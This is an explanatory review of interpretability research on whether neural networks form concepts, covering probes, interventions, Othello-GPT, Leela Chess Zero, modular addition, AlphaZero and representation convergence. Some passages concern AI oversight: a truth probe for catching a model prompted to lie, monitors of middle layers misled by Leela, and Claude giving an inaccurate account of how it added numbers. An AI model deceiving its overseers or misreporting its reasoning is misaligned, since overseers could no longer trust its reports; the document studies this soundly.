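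*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real activations, autoencoders with randomly fixed directions or activity patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well when researchers used their features to edit the model's behaviour. Good reconstruction and readable descriptions are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found real features, though these results don't prove that trained autoencoders find none.

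### Changing the activations

An *intervention* tests whether a network uses what researchers have read from it. They predict how its behaviour should change, alter the activations and let the computation continue. The common methods are

- adding a direction: h′ = h + αφ,
- removing features: h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ its activity,
- copying activations from one input's run into another's, which researchers call *activation patching*.

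Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on an image network that counts objects. They took an image containing objects A and B, for which the network answers 2, and made a copy without B, for which it answers 1. When they copied the middle-layer activations at object A from the first run into the second, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both images. Probes could read the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations didn't change the answer. Researchers relying on probes alone would therefore have misidentified which activations affect the answer.

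*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions linking a concept to the broader category it belongs to. In the language model Qwen3 14B, these directions often predicted the category reasonably well but only weakly controlled the words the model produced.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth, which matters more for catching a model lying. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 features changed 27 per cent. Removing sets of features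 that ranked highly only for similarity to the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random sets changed 1 per cent. The gap was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.

Even the shared features did not control whether the network answered honestly. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", regardless of whether the statements were true. If an intervention changes the output, the network uses the altered activations, but this does not show what those activations represent. To find that out, researchers need to test a prediction specific enough to fail. Because a large enough disturbance will change almost any output, they also need to compare the intervention with a random one of similar size and check that the network still produces sensible output.

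### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours?

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its only input was sequences of symbols from a set of 60, one for each playable square. The researchers did not give it the rules or tell it that the game had a board or coloured discs.

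After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

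Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Hewitt and Liang distrust flexible probes like these, but on an untrained network they were still wrong about 25 per cent of the time, so their flexibility alone could not explain the low error. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

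They also tested whether it uses the board. For a chosen square, they repeatedly adjusted the activations x in the direction that made the probe's reading match an altered board:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the mismatch between the reading and the altered board. If the network relies on this representation, its predictions should become the legal moves on the altered board. The researchers counted every illegal move it included and every legal one it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

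Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white in their tests, which showed that the network did represent the board linearly.

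Some algebra shows why the linear probe failed to find each disc's colour. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add m and t in any proportion but can't multiply them, while a non-linear probe can. The network's task didn't require colour, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

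With the right direction, researchers could intervene by simply adding a push towards "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the older, more complicated method. The case illustrates what Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". "Mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts, but the researchers had started with the colours a spectator sees. If they had stopped at linear probes for colour, they could easily have reported that the network had no representation of the board.

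### Does Othello-GPT really have a board?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) supported this result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. However, Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the full board. It may use simpler rules when the board is nearly full, although altering the board representation still changes its predictions at that stage.

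Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, described many of the network's neurons with short rules, such as responding when a particular diagonal makes a move legal. Such rules accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one layer. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the network became worse at predicting moves that were legal because of that pattern. Its predictions of moves that were legal for another reason worsened much less. The network does represent the board, but it seems to use that representation through many local rules rather than one general rule for trapping discs.

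*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead tests how a trained model generalises from a small amount of new information. If a model trained on Othello represents the state of the board, it should generalise according to that state. The models tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves, so they could treat two different boards as similar if both allowed the same moves.

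The most serious challenge concerns a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones, drawn from a set of about 140,000 that included games held back for testing. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this network may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both lead to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. This network was weaker from the start. Its top prediction was illegal about 5 per cent of the time, and probes read the board from it with an error of 9.4 per cent at best. Even so, a probe that works well on ordinary games would give little warning of how badly the network fails on unusual ones.

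Cao and colleagues looked for signs of such failures inside the version trained on random games. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. A simpler detector, which needs no labels, measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but far too unreliable to serve as an alarm. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these signals affect the network's moves.

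### When a network finds the answer and plays something else

Researchers can also identify a mechanism correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained by AlphaZero's method. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found that its network looks ahead when choosing a move. It represents later moves in the winning sequence, and disturbing those representations changes its choice.

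Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would rank first if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", almost half of them with solutions ending in checkmate. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the single connection that carries information about this third move back to the first often made the winning move less likely, as expected if the network uses look-ahead.

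The network lost the correct moves in its last layers, which favoured safer ones. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers took some of Stockfish's hand-written features, including king safety and threats, and used them to shift the network's activations away from safer play. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at one late layer recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously got right.

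The training objective didn't favour this caution. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93 per cent of its weight on the winning move. These positions probably never came up in training, so a habit that works in ordinary games carried over to puzzles where it fails. The researchers ran their causal tests on only one network, and Stockfish's features are proxies for whatever Leela represents. Even so, a supervisor monitoring the middle layers would see the checkmate and expect a move that the network then doesn't play.

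### A standard of evidence

Freiesleben's two tests for a concept, that part of the network responds to it and that altering this part changes what the network can do, cover much of what these studies require. The championship network and the forgotten puzzles are reasons to add a test under unfamiliar conditions. Good evidence that a network has a concept would then show that the concept is:

- *Readable.* A probe finds it in examples it wasn't trained on and clearly beats a suitable control, or a feature found without labels reappears when researchers repeat the search.
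- *Used in behaviour.* Changing the representation changes what the network does in the way the concept predicts, and by more than a random change of similar size.
- *Stable under new conditions.* Both results hold for inputs unlike those the researchers started with, including cases where other tendencies in the network pull against the concept.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games meets the first two conditions for "mine" and "yours", and its success on impossible boards is good evidence for the third. Researchers can read the board fairly well from the championship version's activations, but its behaviour becomes unreliable after a few unusual moves. They can also read Leela's look-ahead, which affects its choices, but in thousands of puzzles it doesn't decide the move.

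## Do networks form concepts that nobody gave them?

Othello-GPT represents a board that nobody described to it. Such a result proves more when the network had less to copy from people. A network that learns arithmetic from bare symbols, with almost nothing to copy, is therefore a better test than a language model, which can copy nearly everything people have written down.

### Adding on a circle

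Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers, and tested it on the rest.

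The network soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers then found that it had placed the numbers on a circle and was adding their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line. On a line, turning 15 into 3 takes a further step, which adding angles on a circle makes unnecessary.

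Let P be the number of hours and w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. To add a and b, the network:

1. represents a as (cos wa, sin wa) and b as (cos wb, sin wb),
2. combines them into the angle of the sum, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb,
3. gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc, which equals cos(w(a+b−c)).

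A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle here is 2π × k(a+b−c)/P, so the cosine is 1 only when P divides k(a+b−c). Since P is 113, which is prime, and k is smaller than 113, P must then divide a+b−c. This happens only when c is the correct answer, so every wrong answer scores less than 1.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 7 sits at 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 sits at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. This is the point at 90 degrees, where 3 sits. The answer 3 scores cos 360° = 1.

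But 2 and 4 both score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close, and on a 113-hour clock the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. A second circle helps. With k = 5 each hour is 150 degrees, and the near misses fall in different places:

| Answer to 7 + 8 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
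| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network in the experiment used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else made it perform slightly better. The test also covered every sum the network hadn't trained on, so no unfamiliar inputs remained untested.

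The circles formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat, so test results alone would not have revealed the change. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on this task don't all learn the same method. They called the method described above the Clock and found an alternative, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention was fixed. Attention sets how much each input contributes, and when it can vary, it gives the network a way to multiply. The Clock requires multiplication, while the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values.

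It works with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 7 and 8 the midpoint lies at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies at 45 degrees, directly across the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are different. In the formula, the score picks up an extra factor:

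|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock that factor is 0.97, and for 1 and 7 it is 0. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 33 per cent with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on one circle don't on another.

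Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, think the Clock and the Pizza are nearly the same method. They compared hundreds of trained networks, analysing all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In both kinds of transformer, the first layer's values lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. This was true even of a network Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

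*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, November 2026) points the other way. The team varied the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. Every rule that got the network beyond memorising produced the same circular method, and their checks ruled out the Pizza. The two papers may be compatible, because Sager and colleagues fed in the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut shape instead of a disc in networks of that design.

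*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity and lists seven earlier studies that found it. The number of neurons involved varies much more. In Sager and colleagues' networks, standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, while a rule that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks tolerated random deletion of neurons better, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Finding the concept in one network therefore gives a researcher a good idea of what to look for in the next, but not of where to look or which sums that network will handle poorly.

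### Objects in networks that label scenes

A network trained to label scenes in photographs can learn to detect objects, even though its training labels are scenes such as "bedroom" or "street" and not objects such as "bed" or "car". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained one on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. They then showed online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that didn't fit. Of the 256 units in the last layer they examined, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp.

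The researchers compared two explanations for why the network had units for these objects, using photographs in which people had marked every object. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one scene from another. The researchers also removed as much as they could from bedroom photographs without changing the network's answer. The bed remained in 87 per cent of these photographs and the window in 21 per cent. The network seems to have formed the concepts that were useful for its task.

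Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the workers with a measurement. For each unit they marked the parts of the images where it was most active, and used a separate vision program to mark where each object was. The match between the two is

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region.

The last convolutional layer of their network had 512 units, which together matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. The researchers counted any score above 4 per cent as a match, a low threshold. The aeroplane unit scored 9 per cent, but it separated aeroplanes from other objects in photographs from a different collection with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scene labels had included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not "aeroplane".

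They also tested whether the network uses these units, by switching some of them off and asking it to tell ski resorts from other scenes:

| Units switched off | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the top 20 lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scene categories only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent, so the damage was specific to ski resorts.

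Scene labels might still have supplied the object concepts indirectly, since people who sort pictures into kitchens and bedrooms are thinking about ovens and beds. Bau and colleagues therefore examined networks that generate pictures and receive no labels. In one that had learned to produce kitchens, a middle layer had 19 units specific to objects and 41 specific to parts of objects. In another that produced churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky. This test is more demanding than the one with ski resorts, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to remove trees and leave a plausible church.

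These units may not deserve the name "object detector". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, point out that a unit's 60 strongest responses show only the top of its range. If 50 of the 60 are lamps, the unit gets a precision of 0.83, even if it misses most of the other lamps in the collection and responds moderately to thousands of things that aren't lamps. When they counted hits and false alarms across whole collections of images, even the most selective units had either a low hit rate or a high false-alarm rate, including units that earlier researchers had called object detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the share of units with a recognisable meaning varies widely between network designs and training sets.

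Both sides can be right, because a unit can contribute to the network's concept of a lamp and affect its answers without reliably indicating that a lamp is present. A supervisor who relied on the "person" unit to detect people would be making the mistake Gale and colleagues describe.

### King safety in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned a hard task without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for human concepts at every layer of its network and at many points in training. The paper defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For instance, the function for having both bishops returns 1 or 0, and the one for king safety returns the score given by the chess engine Stockfish. The study used Stockfish's functions and 116 written by the researchers, such as whether a pawn is pinned to the king.

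For each concept, layer and stage of training they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and penalised it for using many activations. They scored most of the probes by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network served as controls, and so did probes for random numbers, which scored zero everywhere.

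For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, they rose steeply across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position reached an r² above 0.75. An opponent's threat to checkmate on the next move kept getting easier to detect through all the layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's replies before any search begins.

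The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the numbers of pieces, the weights converged on roughly the values beginners learn, such as a queen being worth far more than a knight. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) was the first of the broader concepts to matter, after about 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000, and their importance grew substantially from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of the program without seeing these results. He thought the version at 64,000 steps differed from the one at 32,000 mainly in its understanding of king safety. The later version won 79 of their 100 games and lost one.

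So AlphaZero appears to have acquired something like a concept of king safety, though *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* did not test whether the network uses it. The shifts of Leela's activations described earlier are better evidence of use, but Leela is a different network.

An r² of 0.75 also leaves up to a quarter of the variation unexplained. One possible reason is that the penalty on the probes kept them from reading information that the network spreads over many activations. The researchers suspect this for concepts involving pawns, some of which the probes could barely read. In other cases, AlphaZero and Stockfish may be measuring different things. The probe's worst errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces to its end, so its formula can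 ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

Some of the remainder may be knowledge the researchers had no concept for. When they broke the activations into components without using labels, most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

Training AlphaZero again from a different starting point produced much the same pattern of concepts but different move preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, one trained network assigned 93 per cent probability to one of Black's two standard replies, while another assigned 89 per cent to the other. Grandmasters consider the two replies about equally good. Knowing that both networks represent king safety would not help anyone predict which reply each one favours.

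### Maps without sight, and grids by design

A chess network receives the whole board at every move, but an agent moving through a building has to work out the layout from partial information. Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained simulated agents without cameras to reach a given point in buildings they had never been in. Each agent sensed only its own position and heading and kept a memory that it updated at every step. The agents reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, largely by following walls.

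The researchers then passed the memory of an agent that had finished its journey to a second agent, which had to make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and left out the first one's detours. A decoder could also reconstruct a rough plan of the open space from the memory. The designers had supplied the agent's coordinates as an input, but not walls or rooms, and the training objective did not include building a map. The shortcuts are stronger evidence than the decoded plan, because they show an agent using the information in the memory.

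A similar claim about navigation has held up less well. Mammals have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the animal is at any of a set of points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to track position from speed and turning, and some of its units developed similar lattices. Brains and networks appeared to have found the same solution because the problem required it.

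Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained a large number of such networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned to track position, but very few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on how the modellers had encoded the correct answers. Banino and colleagues had trained their network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each respond to one location, rather than to output coordinates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids required particular response curves for these simulated cells, and that plain coordinates did not produce them. Sorscher and colleagues replied that theory predicts which of these choices lead to grids, so the pattern is no accident. But if that is right, whether grids form still depends largely on the choice of targets, and tracking position does not produce them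 by itself.

DeepMind's designers did not program the grid into their network, so it was not a supplied concept in the ordinary sense, but it was close to one because they chose training targets that made it likely. The circle in modular addition has persisted through changes of architecture and learning rule that the grid has not, which is a good reason to trust it more. Researchers cannot discover this difference by examining a single trained network, however carefully they do it.

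### Features in language models

The longest lists of learned concepts come from language models. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to famous people, cities, errors in computer code or flattery. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. This feature is therefore unlikely to be just a detector for a particular string of letters.

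It is poor evidence that networks form concepts by themselves, however, because people had already named the bridge in Claude's training text. The Anthropic researchers found that the more often the training text mentioned something, the more likely the autoencoder was to have a feature for it. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60 per cent of them had a feature in the autoencoder. A catalogue like this therefore depends partly on what people write about and partly on the autoencoder.

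*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that learned to imitate human chess players at a chosen level of skill. If Maia-3 has a concept of a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, it could have picked it up from players who were looking for forks. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could not have picked up the concept this way.

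Language models give better evidence on this question when they do something their training text doesn't describe. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the answer. Another handled only the last digits, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method people write down.

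## How closely do learned concepts match human ones?

Nobody teaches children to add the way Claude does, but people can follow the method once somebody explains it, because they already have the ideas it uses. Some researchers expect people to be able to understand most learned concepts in this way. They reason that if the world makes some categories more useful than others, any system that learns enough about the world should arrive at the useful ones, and people will already have many of those.

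### Why concepts might converge

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but a person needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the machine will do, because the other details don't affect the parts further away. In the discussion under his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that information which matters in many places is likely to matter to almost any learner, whatever its goals.

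Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. Suppose Alice and Bob study pairs of photographs of the same bird, X₁ from the left and X₂ from the right, and make identical predictions about them. Let A be one of Alice's concepts and B be all of Bob's. The proof needs two conditions:

- Bob's concepts account for everything that links the two photographs, so that P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) P(X₂ | B). Once he has described the bird, seeing one photograph doesn't help him predict the other.
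- Alice can work out her concept from either photograph alone, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If Alice's concept is the species, the two photographs have it in common, and Bob's description already contains everything they have in common. His concepts therefore determine the species, even if he has no word for it. To guarantee that Bob's concepts determine hers, Alice also needs the second condition, that her concept can be recovered from each photograph. Bob's "concepts" might be just a complete copy of the left-hand photograph, or of the right-hand one, because either copy meets the first condition. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

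The condition on Bob is demanding. A network that only has to tell birds from mugs doesn't need to account for everything two photographs share, so the theorem doesn't imply that it represents species. Even where the theorem applies, the calculation of A from B may be complicated. For example, Othello-GPT's activations determined the colour of every disc, but linear probes couldn't read it.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that even humans converge on the same concepts. One cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a third, sometimes imaginary, island while sailing between two others. Anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and some thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies. Another commenter expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction but doubted that "justice" was, since it probably depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary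 history. Wentworth accepts that people's needs and surroundings affect which concepts they use, and that a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions don't blend into one another, so two people who both have the concept of snow will mean the same thing by it. That is plausible for snow, but many of the concepts a supervisor cares about, such as harm or consent, seem closer to justice.

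*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The theorem supports the mathematical account, but only experiments can show what real systems learn.

Most of those experiments concern a related idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), named after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances. A photograph of a duck and the sentence "a duck on a pond" are two views of the same world. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a network trained only on images and a network trained only on text will come to represent that world in similar ways as they improve. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a network that learns more tasks has fewer options.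 A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

### How to compare two networks

Two networks usually have different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. They compare how each network arranges the same items. Suppose an image network processes seven photographs and a language model processes their captions. These are the distances each network puts between the duck and the other six items:

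| Item | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 1 | 2 |
| Swan | 2 | 3 |
| Toy duck | 3 | 7 |
| Pond | 6 | 4 |
| Mug | 8 | 8 |
| Kettle | 9 | 9 |

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours on which the networks agree:

s = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / k,

where N₁ and N₂ are the two sets of neighbours. With k = 3, the image network's neighbours are the goose, the swan and the toy duck, which all look like ducks. The language model's are the goose, the swan and the pond. Two of the three match, so s = 0.67, and the networks' overall score is the average of s over all the items. This sounds high, but picking three of the six items at random would give 0.5 on average. With 1,024 items and k = 10, unrelated networks score only about 0.01.

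Other measures use all the distances. The correlation between the two columns above is 0.81. If the language model put the mug at 80 instead of 8, the correlation would fall to 0.52, but the overlap would stay at 0.67 because the mug was never among the nearest three. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) correlates the distances between every pair of items in this way. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also depends on the whole arrangement, but it mostly reflects the few directions along which the items differ most.

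### Three tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more the nearest neighbours in its representations overlapped with those in a vision model's. Several teams re-examined this result in 2026.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. Some networks had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were items, and with so many dimensions even unrelated networks get a positive CKA score. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so their best match is higher even if the networks are unrelated.

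To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times. They took the score that only 5 per cent of such comparisons would exceed, τ, as the new zero:

s′ = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

With a threshold of 0.5, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.6 to 0.2. The researchers applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are increasingly similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place the items.

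Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that the neighbours were close enough to mean much. Among 1,024 items, a photograph of a particular car may have no close match, so both networks place it nearest to another vehicle and appear to agree. Among millions, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed strongly.

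The link between a language model's ability and its overlap with the vision model also weakened. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer had noticeably more overlap at k = 10, but the trend returned when the researchers raised k to 10,000 neighbours, or 1 per cent of the collection. When they tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items, overlap no longer rose with scores on reasoning tests.

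In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst and colleagues suggest that poor captions were obscuring the trend. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of the picture. For 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones written by people. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Overlap didn't rise significantly with scores on a mathematics test, perhaps because pictures have little to do with arithmetic.

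### How these results fit together

The results conflict less than they seem to, because "nearest" means something different in each test. An item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024, but the closest 0.001 per cent of a collection of a million. Two networks might agree in the smaller collection just by putting ducks with other water birds, whereas in the larger one they have to agree on which photographs of ducks are most alike. Gröger and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues both used 1,024 items, so the agreement they found is real but concerns broad groups. Herbst and colleagues also found that this agreement grows with the networks' ability when the captions describe the pictures well, but better captions may not produce agreement on finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer descriptions for a set of photographs, agreement rose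 until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models.

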